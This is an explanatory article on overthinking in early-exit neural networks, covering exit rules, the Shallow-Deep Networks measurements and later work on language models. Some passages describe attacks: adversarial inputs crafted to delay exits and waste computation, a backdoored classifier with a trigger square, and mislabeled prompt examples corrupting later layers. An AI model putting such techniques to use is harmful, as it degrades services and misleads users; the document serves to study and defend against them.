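# Overthinking in early-exit neural networks and how attackers exploit it

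## How early exits work and why easy inputs leave early

A neural network overthinks when it keeps computing after one of its earlier layers could already have given the correct answer. Early exits reduce this wasted work by letting the network stop partway and return the answer it has at that point, so simple inputs take less computation than difficult ones. This matters most on phones, sensors and other devices with little power to spare, though it also saves money for operators of large services. However, because the amount of computation depends on the input, anyone who controls the input has some control over how much computation the network does, which attackers can exploit.

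The term "overthinking" comes from human psychology, where people who think too long about a simple task work slowly and sometimes confuse themselves. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) applied it to image classifiers and found that these networks overthink on most inputs. They distinguished wasteful overthinking, where the extra layers add computation without changing a correct early prediction, from destructive overthinking, where the extra layers change a correct early prediction into a wrong final one.

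### From a stack of layers to a network with exits

Early-exit networks are stacks of layers. Each layer is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The first layer turns the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of numbers. The second layer turns that list into another, and so on through the last layer. Running the network once from input to output is called a forward pass. In an image classifier, the early layers detect simple features such as edges, and the later layers combine these into larger patterns such as faces.

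At the top of the network, a classifier produces one raw score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network returns the class with the highest probability, and that probability is usually called the network's confidence, a term that refers only to this number.

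An ordinary network runs every layer for every input. To make it a multi-exit network, designers attach small internal classifiers to some of the intermediate layers. Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues (2020) give the general form in *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* Layer i produces a list of numbers, hᵢ, and the internal classifier cᵢ uses that list to make its own prediction, yᵢ = cᵢ(hᵢ). Each internal classifier usually has only one or two layers. Early layers of an image network produce many numbers, so the classifier first reduces how many there are, for example by averaging over regions of the image.

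Choosing where to put the exits is hard because the number of possible placements grows exponentially with the network's depth. A simple approach is to space them at set percentages of the network's total computation. Designers can train all the exits together with the main network, or train the network one layer at a time. They can also freeze a trained network's weights and train only the internal classifiers at the exits, which leaves the network's original final answers unchanged.

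The multi-exit network runs its layers in order, as before. At each exit except the last, the internal classifier produces its probabilities and an exit rule tests them. If they pass, the network returns that classifier's prediction and skips the later layers. Otherwise, it continues to the next exit. An input that reaches the last exit gets that exit's prediction without a test.

### Three exit rules, one easy picture and one hard one

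The network in this example and the probabilities below are invented. The network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and it has three exits: two internal classifiers and the final classifier. The easy picture shows a cat facing the camera, and the hard one shows a cat from behind, half hidden by a curtain.

| Picture | Exit | Cat | Dog | Fox | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
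| Easy | 2 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Easy | 3 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| Hard | 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

The most common rule is to stop as soon as the network's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, exceeds a threshold. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) describes this as the typical choice for classifiers. With a threshold of 0.9, the easy picture leaves at exit 1, where "cat" has a probability of 0.95. The hard picture's highest probability is only 0.45 at exit 1 and 0.60 at exit 2, so it runs through the whole network and is classified as a cat at exit 3.

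Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, used entropy instead, a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

*DistrEE* (2025) explains that entropy is high when the classes have similar probabilities and low when one class has most of the probability. With three classes and natural logarithms, entropy ranges from 0 (all the probability on one class) to about 1.10 (a third on each). The network stops when entropy falls below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the easy picture again leaves at exit 1, with an entropy of 0.23, and the hard one again goes to the end. The entropy and confidence rules agree here, but they can differ because entropy also depends on how probability is spread among the losing classes. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give the same confidence as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but their entropies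 are 0.67 and 0.95.

Under a patience rule, the network stops when enough consecutive classifiers predict the same class, regardless of how high their probabilities are. *BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses a counter that goes up by one when a classifier agrees with the one before it and resets to zero when it does not. The network stops when the counter reaches a set value. Patience here means the number of consecutive classifiers that must agree, so a patience of two corresponds to a counter value of one in the paper. With a patience of two, the easy picture leaves at exit 2, after both classifiers predict "cat". It cannot leave at exit 1, however high the confidence there, because there is no earlier prediction to compare. The hard picture gets "dog" and then "cat", so the counter stays at zero and the pass continues to exit 3.

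*A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) also lists exit rules that pool the outputs of several classifiers, and others in which a separate small network learns when to stop.

### Why typical pictures leave first

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, illustrate the difference between easy and hard inputs with two photographs of horses. A small model recognises the horse in a standard pose, but only a network that uses more computation recognises the one seen from a rare viewpoint. When they sorted test images by exit, the pictures of red wine and volcanoes that the first exit classified correctly looked typical of their class, while those that needed the last exit looked unusual. Kaya and colleagues found the same pattern in images of Persian cats and golden retrievers. The first internal classifier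 recognised typical animals but failed when something hid part of the animal or the camera had zoomed out.

Easy inputs probably leave early because the simple patterns that shallow layers detect are enough to classify them. A typical photograph of a cat contains the same simple patterns as most training photographs of cats, at about the usual size and position, and a small classifier can separate cats from dogs on those patterns alone. A photograph of a cat behind a curtain lacks some of these patterns and adds the curtain's. To classify it, the network has to combine evidence from across the whole image, which only the later layers do. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because it rests largely on people looking at a few sampled images from a few classes.

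An input is "easy" only for a particular network under a particular exit rule. An image that a person recognizes at once may be hard for a network, and an image that is easy for one network may be hard for another. Teerapittayanon and colleagues tested two multi-exit networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network built on AlexNet, an eight-layer design, classified 65.6% of the test images at its first exit, while the one built on the much deeper ResNet-110 classified 41.5% at its first exit. The test images were the same, but the networks differed in their layers, exit positions and thresholds.

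Hard inputs do not always benefit from depth, either. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes "futile" inputs, which no exit classifies correctly. These tend to get low confidence scores at every exit, so under a confidence rule they pass through the whole network and are still misclassified.

### What the exits save

The average cost of an answer follows from two lists of numbers. Let Cₖ be the cost of running the network as far as exit k, as a share of the cost of the full network, and let qₖ be the share of inputs that leave there. Then

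average cost = q₁C₁ + q₂C₂ + … + qₙCₙ

Suppose the three exits of the cat network cost 0.3, 0.6 and 1. If 60% of pictures leave at the first exit, 25% at the second and 15% at the third, the average is 0.18 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.48, a little under half the cost of running every layer each time. If the shares shift to 30%, 30% and 40%, the average rises to 0.67. If no picture leaves early, it is 1, plus the small cost of the internal classifiers that ran for nothing. (Efficacy, a measure that later work uses, condenses how early inputs leave into one number, close to 1 when nearly all of them leave very early.)

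BranchyNet showed that such savings were possible in practice. Others had already attached simple classifiers to the layers of an image network, but Teerapittayanon and colleagues allowed larger exit branches and trained them jointly with the main network. On handwritten digits, 94.3% of images left their version of the small LeNet network at the first exit, and the network ran 4.7 times faster on a graphics processor with no loss of accuracy. The AlexNet version ran 2.4 times faster and gained slightly in accuracy. The ResNet version, which sent 44.7% of images all the way to the last exit, ran 1.9 times faster, but its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%. That ResNet was weak, since a smaller one tested by Kaya and colleagues reached 91.9% on the same data, so the exact exit shares are weak evidence about image classifiers in general. The timings also apply only when images are processed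 one at a time. In a batch, every image must leave before the next batch can start, so one slow image delays the others.

Adding an exit can also reduce the accuracy of the final classifier. When Huang and colleagues attached one internal classifier to a ResNet at various depths, the final classifier's accuracy fell by up to 7% on a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They suspected that training had adapted the early layers to the nearby exit and lost information that later layers required. They also found that early layers capture mostly fine detail, whereas classifying a whole image requires coarse features.

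Their design, MSDNet, addresses both problems. It computes fine and coarse versions of the picture side by side from the first layer, and its exits use only the coarse one. It also connects each layer directly to all later ones, so information that one layer discards can still reach the layers above. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, MSDNet reached about 75% accuracy at an average of 1.7 billion floating-point operations (FLOPs, the usual measure of computation) per image, roughly 6% above a ResNet using the same amount of computation.

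### Setting the threshold

The threshold sets how much accuracy an operator gives up for speed. When the confidence threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.55, the hard picture leaves at exit 2, correctly labeled a cat, and the computation falls from 1 to 0.6. At a threshold of 0.4, it leaves at exit 1 and the computation falls to 0.3, but the network wrongly labels it a dog. Raising an entropy threshold or lowering the patience number also lets more inputs leave early.

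Operators usually choose the threshold by testing values on held-out images. Huang and colleagues start from a computation budget and assume that each exit releases the same fraction of the inputs that reach it. They find the fraction at which average computation fits the budget, then set each exit's threshold so that about that fraction of the held-out images reaching it leave there. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, argue that this works only while later inputs resemble the held-out images, which they often do not in deployment. A threshold that balanced computation and accuracy on the held-out images may then release too many wrong answers or hold back too many right ones.

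Even a well-chosen threshold lets confident mistakes through. Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1 for any image, but it doesn't ensure that predictions with a probability of 0.95 are right 95% of the time. In an example from Zhou and colleagues with a confidence threshold of 0.9, the second classifier gives a wrong class a high score, and the network stops there. Their patience rule continues past that classifier and exits with the correct class. But patience can also fail, because two shallow classifiers can agree on the same mistake.

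*Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (2023) treats overconfidence as a general trait of typical architectures. In *ADC-RANet*, Severino de Araujo, Hollard and colleagues (2026) also found that average confidence was higher than accuracy at every exit of RANet, a multi-exit network that processes a low-resolution copy of the image first. Training on blended pairs of images narrowed the gap but did not close it.

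Kubaty and colleagues argue that calibration is not enough to fix this. Calibration adjusts the probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of predictions made with 70% confidence are right. A calibrated exit's confidence shows how likely its own prediction is to be right, but the decision to stop also depends on whether a later exit would do better, which that confidence does not measure. On the futile inputs, for instance, confidence is low, as it should be, so the network runs all its layers without improving the result.

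### What the exit rule can and cannot check

The ideal rule would stop at the first correct prediction, but it can't be used in practice because the correct answer is unknown. *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?* (2026) formally assumes that the choice of exit depends on the input and the network's parameters, never on the true label. This assumption holds exactly for confidence and entropy thresholds. It also holds for patience, which only compares predictions with one another. All these rules use numbers that the network computes from the input, so changing the input changes those numbers.

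Attackers have long used the same dependence to cause wrong answers. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the output and shift all the pixels a little in the most harmful direction. The attacker can also use this calculation to target the exits without changing the final answer. Suppose small changes to the easy picture lower the probability of "cat" from 0.95 to 0.70 at exit 1 and from 0.97 to 0.75 at exit 2. A confidence rule with a threshold of 0.9 no longer stops at either exit, so the network still returns "cat" but uses 1 unit of computation instead of 0.3. A patience rule would still stop at exit 2, and the attacker would have to make the two classifiers disagree to defeat it.

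## Measuring overthinking in image classifiers: the Shallow-Deep Networks study

An attack on early exits can remove at most the computation that the exits save. In 2019, Kaya and colleagues measured how large that saving could be if image classifiers stopped at their first correct answer. To find that answer, they attached internal classifiers to the middle layers and recorded each one's prediction for every test image.

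The Shallow-Deep Networks study used four standard networks (VGG-16, ResNet-56, Wide ResNet-32-4 and MobileNet) and three sets of small photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain images 32 pixels wide, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Tiny ImageNet contains images 64 pixels wide, in 200 classes, and all four networks were least accurate on it. Each set has 10,000 test images.

### Six internal classifiers and two ways to train them

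Every network had six internal classifiers, placed after the layers closest to 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of the full network's computation. Together with the final classifier, they produced seven predictions per image.

Kaya and colleagues deliberately kept the internal classifiers simple. Each one pools the numbers from its layer into grids of at most 4 by 4, then computes one weighted sum per class. A larger classifier might work out the answer with its own layers, so its success would be weaker evidence about the network underneath. Pooling also limited the growth in network size to about threefold at most, where some networks would otherwise have become up to 18 times larger. The computation per image hardly changed.

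Training the internal classifiers took 25 passes through the training images, with the network's weights frozen. Freezing the weights leaves the network unchanged, so this method shows how an existing network arrives at its answers. But the internal classifiers come out fairly weak, because ordinary training improves only the final answer and doesn't train the middle layers to produce numbers that a small classifier can use.

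The alternative is to train the whole network from scratch together with its internal classifiers. Training then reduces a weighted sum of losses, where a loss is a number that measures how wrong a classifier's predictions are:

total loss = L_final + τ₁L₁ + τ₂L₂ + … + τ₆L₆

Each weight τᵢ starts at 0.01 and rises steadily to the fraction of the network's total computation needed to reach its exit, which is about 0.15 for the first internal classifier and 0.9 for the sixth. Starting low protects the network while training is still unstable. The final values give less weight to early classifiers because they have less capacity to learn.

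The training method made a large difference. On Tiny ImageNet, the original Wide ResNet classified 60.3% of images correctly. Its best internal classifier reached 54.6% with the network's weights frozen and 62.2% after joint training. In VGG-16, the sixth internal classifier beat the original network's 58.6% with both methods, reaching 59.3% with frozen weights and 63.1% after joint training. The frozen-weight result is more informative because the network itself had not changed, so its last layers made the answers slightly worse on average.

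### Wasteful and destructive overthinking, defined

Let y be the true label of an image, ŷᵢ the prediction of internal classifier i, and ŷ_final the final prediction. The network overthinks on the image if ŷᵢ = y for at least one i. What happens by the last layer separates the two kinds:

- wasteful overthinking: ŷᵢ = y for some i, and ŷ_final = y
- destructive overthinking: ŷᵢ = y for some i, but ŷ_final ≠ y

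When Kaya and colleagues calculate wasted computation, they include both kinds, since the network could have stopped at the correct prediction in either case.

Their main example is VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet with frozen weights. All percentages in the table are shares of the whole test set.

| Exit | Cost up to here | First correct here | First correct here, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 24% | 3% |
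| 2 | 0.30 | 15% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 14% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 6% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 8% | 3% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 4% | 1% |
| Final | 1.00 | 4% | – |

These rows cover 75% of the images. All seven classifiers get the other 25% wrong. Those images and the 4% that only the final classifier gets right run through the whole network, for a total of 29%.

Suppose every image left at its first correct prediction. The average cost, as a share of the full network's, would be

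0.24 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.14 × 0.45 + 0.06 × 0.60 + 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.29 × 1 = 0.566

which is a saving of about 43%. Nearly half of it comes from the first exit alone, where 24% of the images would each skip 85% of the work.

The same table shows how often overthinking causes errors. At least one of the seven classifiers is right on 75% of the images, a figure that Kaya and colleagues call the cumulative accuracy, but the final classifier is right on only 59%. The difference of 16 percentage points is destructive overthinking, and it matches the sum of the last column. VGG-16 misclassifies 41% of the test images, so an earlier classifier was right in about two out of five of its errors. Wasteful overthinking occurs on another 55% of the test images, where an internal classifier and the final classifier are both right.

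### Easier tasks waste more

| Dataset | Images that could leave before the end | Ideal saving | Accuracy lost to destructive overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 73% | 4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 81% | 55% | 13 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 69% | 40% | 14 points |

On an easy task, most images don't need most of the network. Destructive overthinking affects more images on the harder tasks, but those tasks also produce many more errors of other kinds. The four networks' average error rates were about 7.5%, 30% and 42% on the three datasets. Destructive overthinking therefore accounts for roughly half of the errors on CIFAR-10 and a third on Tiny ImageNet. The often-repeated figure of up to 50% of misclassifications is the upper end of that range.

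To find out why correct predictions become wrong, Kaya and colleagues examined 46 Tiny ImageNet images that only VGG-16's first internal classifier got right. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. In an image of a banana, the first classifier relied on the fruit's overall shape, while the final classifier relied on details such as the banana's exposed top and predicted "ice cream". Kaya and colleagues suggest that later layers pick up fine details unrelated to the correct class, especially when an image contains more than one object. This hypothesis is based on a few selected images, and later work disputes it.

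### What a confidence threshold recovers

As a practical substitute for stopping at the first correct prediction, Kaya and colleagues used a confidence threshold, which they set on held-out images to fit a computation budget. If none of the seven predictions reached the threshold, the network returned the most confident of them, which need not be the final one. On CIFAR-100, a budget of half the original computation gave these accuracies:

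| Network | Original, full cost | Half cost, frozen weights | Half cost, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 68.9% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-56 | 68.8% | 61.2% | 65.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 75.1% | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| MobileNet | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.0% |

The study's headline result is that early exits cut average computation by more than half on both CIFAR datasets while preserving accuracy. With joint training, this held for VGG-16 and MobileNet, but ResNet-56 and Wide ResNet each lost half a percentage point on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-56 lost three points on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, no network kept its accuracy at half the original computation. At three quarters, three of the four jointly trained networks exceeded their original accuracy and ResNet-56 fell about one point short.

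The threshold did much less to reduce destructive overthinking. Kaya and colleagues report that early exits raised accuracy by up to 8%, a relative gain that corresponds to VGG-16 going from 58.6% to 63.4% on Tiny ImageNet. But that VGG-16 was jointly trained, and its sixth internal classifier reached 63.1% without any exit rule, so nearly all of the gain came from the training. With frozen weights, early exits raised accuracy to 60.4%, a gain of 1.8 points out of the 16 that an ideal exit would recover.

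Correct internal predictions that later layers changed to wrong ones had an average confidence of only about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct internal predictions. These images therefore tend to miss the confidence threshold for exiting early and continue into the layers that make the prediction wrong.

### Disagreement as a warning of error

Low confidence often came with disagreement among the classifiers, and Kaya and colleagues turned this disagreement into a confusion score. For each internal classifier, take the difference between its probability and the final classifier's probability for every class, ignore the signs, and add the differences up. Then add the results for all internal classifiers:

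confusion = D₁ + D₂ + … + D₆, where Dᵢ = Σ |p_final − pᵢ| over all classes

The cat pictures from the previous section show how to calculate the score with two internal classifiers. For the easy picture, D₁ is 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.06 and D₂ is 0.02, which gives a score of 0.08. For the hard picture, D₁ is 0.45 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.90 and D₂ is 0.50, which gives 1.40. The network still classifies the hard picture correctly, so a high score suggests a possible error but doesn't prove one.

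To get the published scores, the study also subtracts the average over the training images and divides by the standard deviation, so 0 means average confusion and 1 means one standard deviation above average. For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, confusion averaged −0.29 for correct final predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. The final classifier's confidence differed less between the two groups, averaging 0.93 and 0.71, a gap of less than one standard deviation. Of the 4,135 images that the network got wrong, 228 (5.5%) had lower confusion than the average correct prediction, and 980 (24%) had higher confidence.

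On this evidence, confusion misses fewer errors than confidence does. But the counts don't include the correct predictions each score would flag by mistake, which also matter for a system that sends doubtful cases to a person. The confusion score also saves no computation, because it can be calculated only after the network reaches its final layer.

### Early exits against a backdoor

A malicious trainer can build a backdoor into a network so that it works normally until a secret mark, called the trigger, appears in the input. Kaya and colleagues examined a VGG-16 network with a backdoor on CIFAR-10. The trigger, a small white square in the bottom right corner, made the network answer "dog". The network classified 92% of clean images correctly. When the square was present, it labeled 98% of images as dogs and was right on only 12%. One CIFAR-10 image in ten is a dog, so many of those correct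 answers were probably for images of dogs.

They then froze the network and trained internal classifiers on it. On images with the trigger, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final classifier 12%. The backdoor thus mostly took effect in the last part of the network, where it overturned correct predictions, just as destructive overthinking does on ordinary images.

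Stopping earlier, at a confidence threshold of 0.8, raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 12% to 84% and reduced the share classified as dogs from 98% to 17%. This is at best a partial remedy, because the experiment covered one trigger in one network on one dataset, and the attacker had not prepared for early exits. The method does not prevent a trainer from making a trigger act in earlier layers, where an exit would return the attacker's answer.

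### How far the measure can be trusted

Both ideal figures, the 43% saving and the 75% cumulative accuracy, depend on an exit that checks the true label. The 75% is an upper limit on accuracy for any rule that picks one of the seven predictions, and a real rule may never come close to it. Savings can exceed 43%. A rule that always stopped at the first exit would save 85%, but it would be right on only 24% of the images. The 43% also depends on Kaya and colleagues' choice to send images that every classifier gets wrong through the whole network. *EERO* (2024), a study of early exits under a fixed computation budget, instead uses an ideal exit that stops early when both the early and the final prediction are wrong. If the 25% of images that every VGG-16 classifier gets wrong left at the first exit, average computation would fall from 0.566 to about 0.35 of the full network's, and the ideal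 saving would be 65% instead of 43%, with the same accuracy.

A more serious weakness of cumulative accuracy is that each image gets seven chances to be classified correctly. Seven classifiers that picked one of ten classes at random would each be right 10% of the time, but at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, of the images. By the definition above, a network of such classifiers would overthink heavily, even though none of its layers had learned anything.

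With 200 classes, seven independent blind guesses would include the right answer for only 3.4% of images, and real internal classifiers share layers and agree far more often than independent guesses would. But a classifier that has narrowed an image down to two dog breeds has a much better chance than one in 200 of guessing correctly. The first classifier was right on 46 images that the other six all got wrong. The other six also all failed on about 2,500 images that the first got wrong, so the first was right on 1.8% of the images where the rest failed. Blind guessing would have got about 13 of these images right, and picking at random among 55 plausible classes would have got about 46. Some of the 46 may be real cases of later layers spoiling a sound answer, but the count alone isn't enough to distinguish them from lucky guesses.

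*Zero Time Waste* (2021) introduced a related measure, hindsight improvability, which is the share of a classifier's misclassified inputs that at least one earlier classifier labeled correctly. For VGG-16's final classifier on Tiny ImageNet, it would be 16 out of 41, or 39%. This measure makes networks with different error rates easier to compare, but it still counts lucky guesses. The paper also proposed a remedy in which later exits reuse the predictions of earlier ones, with the largest gains at the later exits.

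The results also depend on how good the internal classifiers are. A weak one may miss an answer that its layer already supports, in which case the study underestimates how early the network could stop. In *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. On Tiny ImageNet, a ResNet-50 using a quarter of the full computation reached 38.5% accuracy when its weights were frozen while the classifiers were trained, and 53.0% when both were trained together. Two-layer classifiers also helped, raising accuracy at the same budget from 26.4% to as much as 34.0% on a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with frozen weights.

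Joint training can lower accuracy at full compute, a drawback that the 2019 results did not show. When Kubaty and colleagues trained the small vision transformer on the full ImageNet, joint training reached 68.4% at full compute, while a network trained first and then frozen reached 71.6%. They got the best results overall by training the network alone first and then continuing with the classifiers attached. On ResNet-50, this method reached 67.2% at full compute, about two points more than joint training from scratch, and the two methods were nearly equal in accuracy at a quarter of the compute.

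They also retested the loss weights from 2019. Under joint training, those weights lowered accuracy by 3.75 points at a quarter of the compute and raised it by 0.94 points at full compute. The rising weights therefore favour later exits over the early ones that save the most compute. *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025) similarly objects to fixed weights in general because they apply the same trade-off to every image, so training can shape early layers mainly to serve deeper exits, even for images that should exit early.

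### Later measurements and a dispute about the cause

The 2019 percentages describe networks designed between 2014 and 2017, working on very small photographs, so they are a poor basis for estimating how much computation a current model wastes. Researchers have repeatedly found overthinking since then, and *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found it in the later layers of language models. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) makes a parallel distinction for reasoning models, between "verbose" and "harmful" overthinking.

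Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, found overthinking in MSDNet, a network that Huang and colleagues had designed for early exits. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose at every exit, but about 30% of the test images got a correct prediction at one exit and a wrong one at some later exit. For about a quarter of the images, the probability of the true class fell by at least 0.5 between an earlier exit and a later one. For one image, it was about 75% at the second exit, almost zero at the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and near zero again at the last.

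Jazbec and colleagues' 30% is not directly comparable with the 13 points that Kaya and colleagues found on CIFAR-100, because it also includes images that the network began to misclassify partway through but classified correctly at the end. Kaya and colleagues counted only images that were misclassified at the end.

Jazbec and colleagues also showed that the gap between cumulative and final accuracy can shrink because cumulative accuracy falls, not because final accuracy rises. They tried two ways to stop MSDNet from losing correct answers. One keeps the most confident prediction so far. The other multiplies the class scores from all exits so far, so that a class with a score of zero at one exit can't be predicted later. Both narrowed the gap, but mainly because fewer images were classified correctly at even one exit. By this measure, a network whose early exits were always wrong would show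 no overthinking.

In practice, avoiding destructive overthinking has improved accuracy only modestly. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) reports that a small MSDNet with early exits reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with a reference of 71.6%, while using about half of its layers.

The cause of overthinking remains unsettled. *Explaining overthinking in Multi-Scale Dense networks* (Voorhout, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, challenged the idea that later layers focus too much on detail. In the networks that Kaya and colleagues studied, early layers process small patches of the image and later layers process larger ones. MSDNet gives every exit coarse features that cover the whole image, so it should overthink much less if that idea is right. But a version with five exits changed a correct answer to a wrong one at a later exit on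 about 18% of CIFAR-100 test images, and Grad-CAM showed no clear pattern in what the different exits relied on.

Voorhout then asked whether each exit specialises in a certain type of image. If so, a separate network should be able to predict from an image which exit suits it. His first attempt, on CIFAR-100, found no such link. To check that the method could work at all, he made artificial pictures of handwritten digits with built-in levels of difficulty. Some required the network to recognise one digit, while others required it to subtract the smallest of two or four digits from the largest. The separate network chose the right one of five exits 52% of the time, well above the 27% it could have reached by always choosing the most common exit. The method failed again on ordinary photographs. Even when the separate network only had to choose between the first and last exits, it was right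 on 43% of CIFAR-100 images and 50% of pictures of house numbers, no better than random guessing.

He concluded that chance in training is the more likely cause. Joint training reduces the combined loss of all the exits, so it can change the shared weights in ways that help four exits but hurt the fifth. The starting weights, the order of the training images and other chance factors may then affect which exit does worse on which image. Consistent with this, extra training to make the exits work together, partly by training the earlier ones to match the last one's outputs, reduced overthinking on CIFAR-100 from about 18% to 14%.

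The failed prediction is only limited evidence against specialisation. When both exits classified an image correctly, a formula that weighed computation against confidence decided which one counted as the right choice. For those images, the separate network had to predict the formula's result, which has little to do with why one exit succeeds where another fails. Voorhout acknowledges that specialisation may exist in a form his method could not detect, and he did not test whether chance explains destructive overthinking. Training the same network several times from different starting weights would test this directly. If chance is the cause, each trained network should overthink destructively on largely different images.

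## Overthinking and early exit in language models

The networks in the previous section classify photographs. Language models are transformers that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has a list of numbers called its hidden state, which every layer updates. Attention first brings in information from other tokens, then a feed-forward step processes each token's list separately. Each layer adds its result to the list it received, so a middle layer's output has the same form as the last layer's and may already be enough for an answer.

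An experiment can show that a middle layer holds the answer without offering any rule for stopping there. Whether an exit rule can detect when the layer holds the answer is a separate question, though people often merge the two.

### Text classifiers: DeeBERT and the patience rule

BERT, which Google released in 2018, reads a whole text at once, and users adapt it to tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. In *DeeBERT*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020) added internal classifiers between the layers of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model. They trained each network as usual, then froze it and trained the internal classifiers. The exits use BranchyNet's entropy rule.

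With early exit, the smaller RoBERTa took 33% less time on sentences from film reviews with no loss of accuracy, and BERT took 40% less time with a loss of 0.6 points. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, BERT took only 11% less time with the same loss. Xin and colleagues also tested each layer in turn as the exit for every input. In the larger versions of both models, the last several layers improved accuracy little and sometimes lowered it slightly. These results are averages, so they don't show how many answers the last layers corrected or made wrong.

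Zhou and colleagues found a clearer decline in ALBERT, a compact 12-layer relative of BERT. On a paraphrase recognition task, its error rate rose after layer 10 while its entropy kept falling. Lower entropy means higher confidence, so the decline could not be detected from the network's confidence.

Zhou and colleagues' patience rule, set to require agreement among seven consecutive classifiers, raised ALBERT's average score on eight language tasks from 84.4 to 85.1 and made it 1.57 times faster. Accuracy peaked at about this setting and fell when they required more agreement, which suggests that the gain came partly from stopping early and not only from the extra training of the internal classifiers. BERT's accuracy on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, instead fell from 84.5% to 83.6%. They suspect this is because BERT's original training never connected its middle layers to an output.

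They also argue mathematically that patience can improve accuracy. If each internal classifier is wrong 20% of the time, the chance that five in a row are all wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But this calculation assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent. Xin and colleagues found that predictions from different layers were highly correlated, and that combining several layers did not significantly improve results. Agreement between neighbouring layers is therefore weaker evidence that a prediction is correct than the calculation suggests.

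The patience rule made ALBERT harder to fool. TextFooler, a program that alters a text until a classifier gets it wrong, cut ordinary ALBERT's accuracy on one set of sentence pairs from 89.6% to 5.5%. Accuracy fell to 9.2% with confidence-based exits and to 19.3% with the patience rule. Later attacks on DeeBERT and on the patience rule instead reword the text to delay the exit.

### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

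A generative language model writes one token at a time. It takes the latest token's hidden state after the last layer, rescales it (a step called LayerNorm) and multiplies it by a table of weights, W, to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. A method called the logit lens applies the same two steps to the hidden state h at a middle layer ℓ:

scores at layer ℓ = W · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

The token with the highest score is the one the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. Because the logit lens adds no trained classifier, its result depends only on the model. But it can miss an answer that a middle layer encodes in a form W can't decode.

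In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) read every layer of the 32-layer Llama 1 7B in this way while it completed a short Python function. A token needed 23.45 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule that needed no computation of its own would have saved at most 26% of the computation. The readings could also reach the final token, change, and then return to it. For one token, "range" appeared as early as layer 7, was replaced by other predictions between layers 22 and 26, and then reappeared. This is a single prompt, but it shows why a correct early reading may be hard to recognise.

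### Misleading examples in the prompt

Users often prompt a model with solved examples, such as several labeled reviews, followed by a new review for it to label. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested what happens when the labels are wrong. In their main experiment, they swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive review might be marked "negative". They tested 11 models on 14 sets of texts. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, was 28 points less accurate after 40 mislabeled examples than after 40 correct ones.

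The logit lens showed that this damage occurred in the later layers. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels were correct or wrong. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every set of texts. From there on, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with wrong ones.

Halawi and colleagues then removed the late layers altogether, which gave these average accuracies:

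| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

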